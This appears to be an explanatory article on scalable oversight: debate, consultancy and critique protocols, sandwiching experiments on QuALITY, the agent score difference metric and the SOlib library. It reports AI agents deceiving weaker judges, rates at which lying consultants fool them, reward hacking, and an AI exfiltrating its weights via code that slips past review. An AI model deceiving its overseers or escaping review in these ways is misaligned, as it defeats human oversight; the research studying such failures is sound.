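# Shared benchmarks and software libraries for comparing scalable oversight protocols

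## Oversight protocols and why their results are hard to compare

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks where they outperform the supervisor. Researchers have proposed several procedures for it, the best known being debate between two AI systems, and have tested some of them on people and language models. The trials used different questions, supervisors and scores. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argued that the field therefore had no systematic way to compare procedures. It offered a benchmark (a common test with a common score) and a software library that runs any procedure through it.

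Human raters already miss errors when companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a model trained to criticise answers to check ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". The model found hundreds of errors, which training on such ratings would reward.

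An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which one or more strong AI systems produce text and a weaker supervisor then gives a verdict, or a probability for each possible answer. The strong systems are called agents, whatever role they play. The supervisor is called the judge and may be a person or a language model. Most experiments use questions with known correct answers so that experimenters can measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right.

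### The main protocols

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to win a judge's vote. In one example, about choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to know very little to settle that last point. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

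"AI safety via debate" also draws an analogy to complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time can check answers to problems in NP by itself. With two perfect debaters and polynomially many turns, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. Real debaters are not perfect, so researchers run experiments, most of which simplify the game by assigning the two debaters opposite answers.

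In consultancy, a single agent argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose the answer, and they choose the wrong one half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge faces one persuasive source that may be lying. In open consultancy, the agent chooses the answer, so the judge's accuracy depends a good deal on how often the agent is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine tasks that included both versions.

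In a critique protocol, a model lists the faults in an answer and the judge uses the list. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that people given such a list found more flaws than people without one, in about the same time. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained caught more bugs than paid code reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of one reviewer and one critic caught about as many real bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones.

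In the naive judge baseline, the judge answers the question without help from any agent. A protocol that does no better than this baseline has not helped the judge, and may have made its answers worse.

Some other proposals turn up often enough to need a line each:

- Iterated amplification, from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems.
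- Market making, which Evan Hubinger put forward in *AI safety via market making*, trains one model to predict what a person will end up believing and a second to write whatever would move that belief furthest from the prediction.
- Prover-verifier games, in the version of Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, train a small verifier against "helpful" provers with correct solutions and "sneaky" provers with wrong ones.

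### Sandwiching

Testing whether a protocol works requires questions that the judge cannot answer but someone else can. Ajeya Cotra suggested a design for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, non-experts and experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the design. The non-experts work with the model and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only mark the result at the end. If the non-experts reach expert level this way, there is some reason to hope that experts using the same protocol could supervise a model more capable than they are.

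Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their own trial. The non-experts could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, which consists of exam questions from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole text. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and the protocol was plain conversation.

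On QuALITY, people scored 49% alone, the model scored 67% with its best prompting, and people with the model scored 77%. The MMLU figures were 57%, 66% and 75%. The gains are large, but each group had only five participants, and the averages leave out one person per group who did far better than the rest without the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, feedback that a supervisor of a superhuman system would not have.

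### The QuALITY experiments

QuALITY became the usual test for debate, although the first results on it were negative. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues ran one-turn and two-turn debates and found that the debates did not help people answer the questions. The judges could look at the story, but only briefly.

Michael and colleagues took the story away altogether. The debaters had it, and the judge had only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters chose to write or quote. Software marked the verbatim quotations, so a debater could quote selectively but could not pass off an invented passage as genuine. Each debater had 750 characters a turn, at most 250 of them quotation, and a lone consultant had twice that. The judge decided when to stop, and earned

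$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 in those roles, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 consultants argued for the right answer (74%) than when they argued for the wrong one (87%).

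A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with language models as the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments each turn, and the debate used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Every debate ran for three rounds, with the transcript capped at 900 words.

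| Who judged | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Naive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael's group credited three changes for debate's success after it failed in 2022: longer debates, judges who could not see the story, and judges who could ask questions. Later results from Khan and colleagues count against two of these. Their human judges were exactly as accurate when they could not ask questions as when they could. Extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate, and weaker model judges got worse after the second round. Hiding the story is therefore the most likely cause, though neither group varied it on its own, and the skill of the debaters had also changed.

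### Information gaps and capability gaps

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap, because the agent sees material that the judge does not. In a capability gap, both see the same material, but the agent reasons better or has tools. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues count tools as a separate kind of gap, which they tested by giving a calculator to the agent but not the judge. This tool gap fits under the capability gap, since the agent and judge still read the same question.

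The good results for debate in these studies come from information gaps. Khan and colleagues also tested a capability gap, with GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments. Both models are now several generations old, so this result is poor evidence about how well debate could work with current ones.

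The information gap had practical advantages at the time. It let experimenters use their best model as the judge, and it forced that judge to rely on the debate, whereas a judge with the same information can ignore the transcript and work out the answer alone. Kenton and colleagues object that the handicap is artificial, because a superhuman system will probably exceed people in abilities such as mathematical and logical reasoning, rather than merely having read a document that they haven't. An information gap also makes the naive judge easy to beat. The debaters quote parts of the story, so a judge might improve simply by reading the quotations, whatever the merits of the arguments.

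### What differed between the studies

Even the three QuALITY studies with results above have little in common beyond the dataset.

| | Bowman and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Four answers, story open for five minutes | Two answers, story hidden | Two answers, story hidden |
| Judge | Hired annotators | Mostly university debaters | 21 selected annotators, or language models |
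| Agent | Chat assistant | People, or GPT-4 | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo, best of sixteen arguments |
| Role assignment | None | Answer assigned | Answer assigned |
| Turns | As many as fit in five minutes | Until the judge stops | Three rounds |
| Main score | Accuracy | Accuracy, and a log score with a charge per round | Accuracy |

Some of these differences are easy to allow for, such as the number of answer choices. Guessing yields 25% with four answers and 50% with two, so the 77% that Bowman's participants reached with four is not necessarily worse than the 84% in Michael's debates with two.

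The score is a bigger problem, because changing it can reverse a single study's conclusion. Michael and colleagues found accuracies of 74% to 84%, well above guessing, in every condition they tested. Their log score also penalizes overconfident mistakes and extra rounds, and a judge who flips a coin at the start and stops there earns −1. Human debate did better than that, averaging −0.89, but human consultancy averaged −1.24 and the two GPT-4 conditions averaged −1.16 and −1.20, all worse than the coin flip.

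The two studies that look most alike are those by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. In both, human judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that were hidden from them, choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Accuracy with debate was 84% in the first study and 88% in the second, a four-point advantage for Khan's version. But the two are level when measured against each study's own consultancy baseline, with a gain of ten points each.

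The order of the two studies reverses when debate is compared with an unaided judge. Khan's unaided ("naive") judges scored 60%, apparently on a separate set of 24 questions, so debate added 28 points. Michael's group didn't test unaided judges, but their judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. If that means they would have scored about 50% unaided, debate added about 34 points.

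The four-point gap between the two studies doesn't show which version of debate is better, because any of several differences in setup could account for it. The debaters were people in Michael's study and GPT-4-Turbo in Khan's. Michael's judges chose when to stop and learned the correct answer after each session, while Khan's had a fixed number of rounds and got no feedback after training.

Subtracting the consultancy baseline does not remove the difficulty, because the baseline also varies with the experimental setup. In Michael's study, replacing human experts with GPT-4 turned debate's ten-point lead into a two-point deficit, partly because consultancy became easier to judge. In Khan's study, replacing human judges with a model made debate less accurate but widened its lead from 10 points to 22, because accuracy under consultancy fell much further. The margin depends on how well the consultant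 lies and how easily the judge is deceived, as well as on the debate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that a win over assigned consultancy is a weak result in any case, because it shows only that hearing both sides beats hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They propose instead to measure the agent score difference, which is the score an agent gets by arguing for the true answer minus the score it gets by arguing for the false one.

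## The agent score difference: definition, worked examples and limits

A positive agent score difference (ASD) means that the agent scores higher by being honest than by being dishonest, and an ASD of zero means that it scores the same either way. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They begin their case for it by criticizing judge accuracy.

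### What judge accuracy leaves out

When researchers use a protocol to train an agent, the judge's verdict is the agent's reward, so the agent learns to do whatever the judge approves of. High accuracy with one agent does not show that the judge favors true answers over false ones, because that agent may have given very few false answers.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge accepts it. Suppose the agent is an ordinary chat model that gets 90% of the questions right and does not try to deceive anyone. OpenTrust then has 90% accuracy, although the judge has checked nothing. If the agent preferred wrong answers, the judge would accept every one of them.

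Real experiments come close to this. When Kenton and colleagues ran open consultancy, the consultant chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who always agreed would have had exactly those accuracy rates. Consultants convinced the judges about as often when they had picked the wrong answer as when they had picked the right one. On one set of programming problems in *When does debate help a weak judge*, the stronger model's answers were right 73.7% of the time, and the judge accepted 86.4% of them under consultancy.

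People also defer to models. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Across this experiment and a second one, they found no overall advantage for the simple protocols they tested. They also re-examined the MMLU trial by Bowman's group, in which people with a chat assistant did better than either did alone. Participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were significantly less likely to answer correctly, but this is suggestive at best because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues think some of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's answer.

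Recchia and colleagues treat deference as a baseline that a protocol must beat, whereas Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want a score on which deference earns no points.

If a test has an information gap, comparing a protocol with an unaided ("naive") judge does not fix the problems with using accuracy as a measure. The naive judge is then so easy to beat that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider it an unfair baseline. Researchers could also check whether more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. They did on the hidden-story questions, but *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, an earlier study from the same code base as the ASD work, found that this relationship did not hold on a test in which the debaters' advantage was in reasoning.

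### The definition

The remedy is to stop letting the agent choose. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one, and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it. $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that answer in a separate conversation, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1.

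Suppose the judge in a consultancy ends up 80% sure of the true answer when the agent defends it, and 60% sure of the false answer when the agent defends that instead. With natural logarithms, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or 0.29. The agent is fairly persuasive in both roles but somewhat more so when defending the truth. If the judge must name one answer, the verdict is right in the first run and wrong in the second, so accuracy is 50%, the same as chance, and doesn't reflect the difference between the judge's two probabilities.

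Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and ASD is 0. ASD is also 0 if the judge gives every agent a probability of 0.7, or any other constant. Accuracy on the agent's own choices could be 90% in all of these cases.

The naive judge comes out differently. Nobody argues, so the judge has the same belief in both runs: $q$ for the true answer and $1-q$ for the false one. ASD is then

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

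which is the log-odds of the truth. A judge who is 80% sure of the right answer without help has an ASD of 1.39, and one who is guessing has an ASD of 0. This may look odd for a measure of incentives, since there is no real agent to give an incentive to. But an agent that earned the judge's belief in its answer would gain by siding with a judge who already knew the answer. A positive ASD is therefore no proof that the protocol helped, and the naive judge's own ASD still belongs next to any result.

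In a debate, the judge reads both sides whichever debater counts as the agent, so the two probabilities add up to 1, apart from chance variation between runs, and ASD is again the log-odds of the judge's belief in the truth. The subtraction therefore adds no information beyond the judge's final probability. It does add information for protocols such as consultancy, where the judge can believe either answer depending on which one the consultant defends.

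### Earlier versions of the idea

Fabien Roger stated the underlying condition a year earlier in *Open consultancy* (2024), a post arguing that researchers should let untrusted AIs choose which side to defend. The best possible argument for the correct answer has convincingness $c_c$, and the best argument for the incorrect answer has convincingness $c_i$. If training has made the agent as convincing as it can be, and it knows both numbers, it will choose the correct answer exactly when $c_c > c_i$. This condition is equivalent to a positive ASD if the two runs contain the best arguments the agent could make.

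A reply under the post disputes that this condition ever held for consultancy. The replier claims they could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who heard only one would accept it. In a debate, the same judge would have to choose between them. More formally, the replier says that the convincingness of the two sides must sum to 1 in a debate but need not in consultancy. Running consultancy in both roles can directly settle this disagreement for a given judge and set of questions. If the replier is right, ASD for consultancy should be near zero on hard questions, even where debate does well.

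Kenton and colleagues had also done much of this calculation in 2024. They ran two consultancies per question, one for each answer, as the earlier debate studies had. For debate, they computed Elo ratings, which are used in chess to infer strength from wins and losses. They counted each model as two players, one that always defended correct answers and one that always defended incorrect ones. They called the gap between the two ratings the correct answer advantage, which is essentially a score difference. It was positive for all five debaters they compared. Khan's group had seen the advantage grow with debater strength on QuALITY, but it did not clearly do so in Kenton's comparison.

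Elo ratings require agents to compete head to head, so they cannot be used for a consultant working alone. ASD requires only a judge who can give a probability, so it can be used with almost any protocol.

### Predicting how often an agent would tell the truth

A positive ASD gives the agent a reason to be honest but does not by itself yield a rate of honesty. For that, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues assume a softmax rule, a standard formula for choosing better-paid options more often. If $s_{\text{true}}$ and $s_{\text{false}}$ are the agent's scores in its two roles, its propensity to argue for the truth is

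$$\pi = \frac{e^{\beta s_{\text{true}}}}{e^{\beta s_{\text{true}}} + e^{\beta s_{\text{false}}}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the agent responds to reward. At $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses each of the two answers with equal probability. As $\beta$ grows, it becomes nearly certain to choose the answer with the higher reward, however small the difference.

In the consultancy example, the scores are log 0.8 and log 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), so the agent would argue for the truth 57% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, this rises to 95%. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator shows that the result depends only on $\beta$ and the difference between the scores, which is a decent reason to treat the difference as the central quantity. Under OpenTrust, the agent would argue for the truth 50% of the time at any $\beta$.

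The expected agent score is the agent's average score over its two roles. In the example it is −0.37 if the roles are weighted equally and −0.35 if they are weighted by the propensity at $\beta = 1$. It is a rough measure of how persuasive an agent is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues plot ASD against it for several agents and fit a line. An upward slope means that more persuasive agents gain more from telling the truth, which is desirable in a protocol meant for future systems.

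The expected judge score is the average quality of the judge's beliefs, given how often the agent would choose each side. When the agent defends the truth, the judge in the example puts 0.8 on the true answer. When the agent defends the falsehood, the judge puts 0.6 on the false answer, and so 0.4 on the true one. The expected judge score at $\beta = 1$ is

$$0.57 \log 0.8 + 0.43 \log 0.4 \approx -0.52$$

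This consultancy does modestly better than a judge who always answers 50%, who would score −0.69. At $\beta = 10$, the consultancy's expected judge score rises to −0.26, because the agent now rarely lies. OpenTrust does much worse. If its judge gives 0.99 to every answer the agent defends, the expected judge score is −2.31, because half of those answers are false.

All of this depends on $\beta$, which nobody has measured. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues set it to 1 in their results, so their agent responds fairly weakly to score differences. It would help to report the expected judge score at several values of $\beta$, since a protocol with a small positive ASD looks poor at $\beta = 1$ and nearly ideal at a very high $\beta$.

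### Log scores and Brier scores

The definition uses logarithms, but a footnote in the ASD paper offers the Brier score as an alternative, and the published results use the Brier score. As defined in PerMetrics, a software library of evaluation measures, the Brier score is the squared difference between each outcome's forecast probability and its actual value (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), summed over outcomes and averaged over forecasts. A judge who gives 0.8 to the correct answer and 0.2 to the incorrect one has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)², or 0.08. Lower is better, so researchers often put a minus sign in front.

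The footnote's version of ASD turns out to be very simple. Let $p$ be the judge's belief in the answer that the agent defends. The squared error on that answer is $(1-p)^2$ if it counts as correct and $p^2$ if it counts as incorrect. Take the difference between these as the agent's score and the squares cancel:

$$p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$$

Subtracting the score in the false run from the score in the true run gives

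$$\mathrm{ASD}_{\text{Brier}} = 2\,(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$$

Now compare this with ordinary assigned consultancy, where the agent defends the true answer half the time. What follows is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental finding. The judge's average probability on the truth is $p_{\text{true}}$ in half the runs and $1 - p_{\text{false}}$ in the other half, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p_{\text{true}} + (1 - p_{\text{false}})\,\right] = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{ASD}_{\text{Brier}}$$

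The subtraction in this ASD adds no information beyond the average probability that judges put on the truth when roles are split evenly, so ranking protocols by either measure must give the same order. An experimenter with records of the judge's probabilities from an old assigned consultancy experiment could estimate its ASD without running anything new.

Running both roles on every question controls for question difficulty. If each question gets only one role, chance decides whether the honest consultant or the lying one gets the harder questions. Running both also gives the experimenter a separate ASD for each question, which shows where lying scores higher than honesty. Kenton and colleagues had the data for this but reported mainly accuracy.

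There is a complication in how a program might compute the Brier version. If it scores each run separately, giving the agent $-2(1-p)^2$ for the answer it defended, the difference is

$$2\left[(1-p_{\text{false}})^2 - (1-p_{\text{true}})^2\right]$$

This formula gives the same result as the footnote's version whenever the two beliefs add up to 1, as they do for a naive judge and approximately do for debate. The two can differ for consultancy. The published averages are compatible with either formula, so anyone comparing new results with them should first check which one the code uses.

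The choice is not a technicality, as a few invented judges show:

| Judge | $p_{\text{true}}$ | $p_{\text{false}}$ | Log ASD | Brier ASD, footnote version | Brier ASD, runs scored separately | Average probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Naive judge, 60% sure | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Suspicious | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
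| Trusting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Trusting, but more discerning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| OpenTrust | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Log scoring gives the suspicious judge 0.69 and the more discerning judge 0.41. The Brier version in the footnote reverses the ranking, giving the suspicious judge 0.20 and the more discerning one 0.60. Scoring the runs separately puts the suspicious judge narrowly ahead again. Researchers could therefore honestly report either protocol as the better one, depending on how they calculated the score.

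The logarithm depends on ratios, so log ASD favours judges who give low probabilities to everybody. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the judge's belief, while going from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.5. The suspicious judge and the first trusting judge have the same gap of 0.1 between their beliefs and the same average probability on the truth, but the suspicious judge has almost six times the log ASD.

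Log scores also have no upper limit. If a judge gives 0.9 to the truth and 0.001 to the falsehood, that question adds 6.8 to the total, enough to outweigh many questions with mediocre scores. Both Brier versions stay between −2 and 2. Because of that limit, under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, the agent argues for the truth only 88% of the time even when the judge is perfect, always believing the truth and never the falsehood.

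Statisticians like both scores because they are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting an honest probability. That is a good reason to use either of them on the judge, but it doesn't help in choosing the agent's score, since the agent is not reporting a belief. Any reward that rises with $p$ will give a higher reward for arguing for the truth on exactly the same questions, and only the size of the advantage changes. *Open consultancy* proposes a third scale, log-odds, as the natural one for rewarding an agent for being convincing. On that scale the difference is 0.81 for the suspicious judge and 1.79 for the more discerning judge, the same order as in the footnote's Brier version.

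It is probably best to score the agent with the reward it will receive in training, because ASD is meant to describe the incentive that reward creates. If no training is planned, the Brier version in the footnote is the easiest to interpret, and it treats suspicious and trusting judges alike.

### Suspicious judges and trustworthy agents

A judge can have a respectable log ASD and still be useless. For example, a judge might assign a probability of 0.02 to the agent's answer when that answer is true and 0.01 when it is false. Its ASD is log 2, or 0.69, the same as for a naive judge who is two-thirds sure of the right answer. Yet if the agent responds to this incentive by always telling the truth, the judge will always reject its answer. The problem is visible in the expected judge score, which is −2.61, and in the Brier ASD, which is 0.02.

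Whether the problem matters depends on how the final answer is chosen after training. *Open consultancy* suggests using the side that the trained agent picks, without going back to the judge. It is then harmless for the judge to give both sides low scores, as long as the true side scores slightly higher. If people will act on the judge's own verdict, any report of ASD should include the expected judge score.

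If training makes the agent reliable, a well-calibrated judge who learns this should trust the agent more, and in the limit will accept whatever it says. The protocol has then become OpenTrust, with excellent accuracy and an ASD of zero. The post makes the same observation about training the judge. If the judge trusts the agent completely, the agent gets full reward every time, so training can no longer change it. The proposed fix is for the judge to rate each argument as though someone else had assigned the side, ignoring that the agent chose it.

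What the judge knows about the agent therefore affects the score. In their consultancy runs, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn the model that questions the consultant that the consultant might not be truthful. A judge working with a popular assistant would expect something very different. Recchia and colleagues criticise assigned consultancy on these grounds. Assigning the answers gives an experimenter equal numbers of right and wrong cases, but it cannot reveal the bias that comes from knowing which answer a generally competent model would choose itself. In their second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online.

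They have their own difference score for this situation, which is how far people move towards the model's answer when the model is right, minus how far they move towards it when the model is wrong. The score is very close to ASD, except that the right and wrong answers belong to different questions and are ones the model actually gave.

### Agents that do not know the answer

ASD compares the rewards for truth and falsehood as though the agent could tell which was which. Often it can't. Suppose that the agent thinks one answer is true with probability $r$, and that its score depends only on whether the answer it defends is true. If it defends the answer it favours, it expects $r \log p_{\text{true}} + (1-r) \log p_{\text{false}}$. Swapping $r$ and $1-r$ gives what it expects from defending the other answer, and the difference between the two is

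$$(2r - 1) \times \mathrm{ASD}$$

An agent has the full incentive only if it is certain of the answer. If it is 70% sure, the incentive is 40% as large, so the 0.29 in the consultancy example falls to about 0.12. If it has no idea which answer is right, it has no incentive either way. A high ASD cannot make an agent right about things it does not know.

It may not even encourage the agent to find out which answer is true. *Open consultancy* gives the example of a mathematical statement whose truth becomes clear only after a long calculation. An agent with an assigned answer has little reason to do that calculation in the open, since half the time it will support the other side. An agent that is free to choose can do the calculation and then defend the result. Assigning answers therefore lets us measure the reward for defending the truth, but not the reward for discovering it.

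In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges were less accurate when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it would have chosen itself than when it argued for a wrong answer the experimenters had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. An ASD averaged over all the questions would then overstate how well the judge copes with the errors that actually occur. Separating the results by whether the agent gets the question right on its own would show how large the problem is, without more runs of the protocol.

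*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) never assigns a model a false answer to defend. A stronger model gives an answer, and the test is whether the weaker judge correctly labels it right or wrong. The paper describes its consultancy as "not weakened by forced false advocacy", which makes it a harder baseline for debate to beat. This seems the better design for estimating how a protocol would perform with current models. It is much less informative about what would happen if an agent started choosing false answers on purpose, which is the case ASD was built for. ASD has a weakness in that case too, because it assumes that a model told to defend a falsehood does it about as well as one trained to deceive.

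### Answers that are neither true nor false

Supervisors will often want help with questions that have no answer key, such as whether a policy is fair or whether a summary leaves out anything important. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with an AI judge in place of human raters, warns that tasks with value judgments or ambiguous correctness may behave differently from the mathematics problems it tested. ASD cannot be calculated for such tasks because there is no true answer to assign.

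Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think their framework can be extended to such cases. Each possible answer or action would have a value, such as a quality rating, instead of being labelled "true" or "false". One natural method is to multiply the agent's score for each answer by that answer's value and add up the results. With values of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the false one, the sum is ordinary ASD. With three draft summaries rated +1, 0 and −1, the sum is the agent's score for the best draft minus its score for the worst, and the middle draft adds nothing.

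This solves the algebraic problem, but somebody still has to supply the values. If experts can rate the drafts, the test is a form of sandwiching and works as before. If the experts disagree about the ratings, a high score shows only that the protocol favours one group's opinion. Anyone using graded values should probably report the score separately for each group of raters, so that readers can see whether the ranking of protocols changes from group to group.

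A similar difficulty affects ordinary questions with correct answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that its accuracy measure covers only the final answer, which a model could reach through flawed reasoning. ASD has the same limitation, since an agent that defends the right answer with an invented proof gets full credit if the judge believes it. A supervisor may not care much about this in mathematics, but someone relying on a safety argument would care a great deal.

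### Rare catastrophic errors

A high average ASD can hide a question on which lying scores better than telling the truth. Suppose that on 99 of 100 questions the judge gives 0.9 to the true answer and 0.3 to the false one, for an ASD of 1.10 each. On the last question it gives 0.3 to the true answer and 0.9 to the false one, for an ASD of −1.10. The average is 1.08, almost the same as if all 100 questions had scored 1.10. But an agent that always argued for the higher-scoring answer would lie every time that last question came up.

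A 1% failure rate is sometimes too high, though it is fine for most purposes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past review and might let an AI system copy its own weights out of the company's control. They propose that future work look at the worst-case ASD, the lowest value a protocol produces, instead of the average.

The lowest value has problems, however. It tends to fall as the test set grows, because there are more chances of a bad result, so comparing two protocols would require using the same questions for both. A single error in the answer key could determine the lowest value, since a judge who correctly rejects an answer mislabelled "true" looks like one whom the agent has fooled. If the judge's probabilities vary from run to run, the minimum will reflect bad luck as well as real weakness. Repeating the worst few questions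 many times would help to distinguish the two.

One could also report a more stable figure, the share of questions on which ASD is negative. It is 1% in the example, and it is the same under log and Brier scoring because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Neither figure can capture failures that the test questions do not contain. Finding those requires a deliberate search for questions on which lying scores higher than telling the truth, which is in effect what an agent in training would do.

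## The SOlib library and its first results

SOlib is the Python library that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released to compute the agent score difference (ASD). Arjun Panickssery started the project as a debate experiment, with exploratory tests on mathematics problems. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir then widened its aim to a benchmark for any oversight protocol and wrote the first version of the library. Jackson Kaunismaa did much of the later engineering and ran the main experiments.

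### How the software works

Suppose a baker makes 24 rolls, sells 9 in the morning and 4 more than that in the afternoon. How many are left? The right answer is 2, but someone who reads "4 more than that" as just 4 will get 11.

An agent in SOlib is anything that takes a context and an assigned answer, and returns text. The context is a list that starts with the question and grows with each speech. For example, an agent given the rolls problem and the answer 11 writes an argument for 11.

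A protocol is a class with a `run` method, which takes an agent, a question and an assigned answer. The method calls the agent and any other participants in the order the protocol requires, passes the context to the judge, and returns the probability the judge gives to the assigned answer. None of these steps requires information about which answer is true.

An experiment method then goes through a labelled dataset in which every question has one true and one false answer. It calls `run` once for each answer and computes ASD from the two probabilities.

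To add a protocol, a user mostly has to write one method. A critique protocol might look like this in simplified Python:

```
class Critique(Protocol):
    def __init__(self, judge, critic):
        self.judge = judge
        self.critic = critic

    def run(self, agent, question, answer):
        context = [question]
        context.append(agent(context, answer))   # argue for the assigned answer
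        context.append(self.critic(context))     # list faults in the argument
        return self.judge(context, answer)       # probability of that answer
```

Removing the critic's line gives the protocol SOlib calls Propaganda, in which the judge receives one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. Removing the agent's line as well leaves the naive judge. Adding a loop of questions and replies to Propaganda turns it into consultancy, and adding a second agent that argues for the other answer turns it into debate.

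SOlib keeps the judge, the agents and the questions separate from the protocol, so a user can change any of them without rewriting the protocol. In the QuALITY studies, there was no easy way to run one group's debate with another group's judge.

### Designs that fit badly

Some protocols besides debate and consultancy fit this structure well. Prover-verifier games, for example, already amount to assigning answers. Protocols that let the agent choose its answer fit less easily.

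In the version of debate tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model writes its own solution and another agrees or disagrees with it, so there is no assigned answer to pass to `run`. A user could work around this by sampling solutions until the first model has produced a right one and a wrong one, then running the protocol on each, with the critic still free to agree or disagree. But the test would lose any question that the first model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it would no longer reflect how often that model is normally wrong.

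SOlib debates also can't be used to test how a judge handles two wrong answers, because each debate contains exactly one correct answer. Elasky and Nakasako allowed for this case in a study of coding and reasoning tasks, where both debaters wrote their own solutions and the judge could reject both. In one coding condition, when both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time under debate and 62% under consultancy.

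Other protocols allow agents to change their answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one that starts with two agents that disagree. In each turn, the agents look for the "crux", the premise or step on which they disagree, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the exchange and picks an answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

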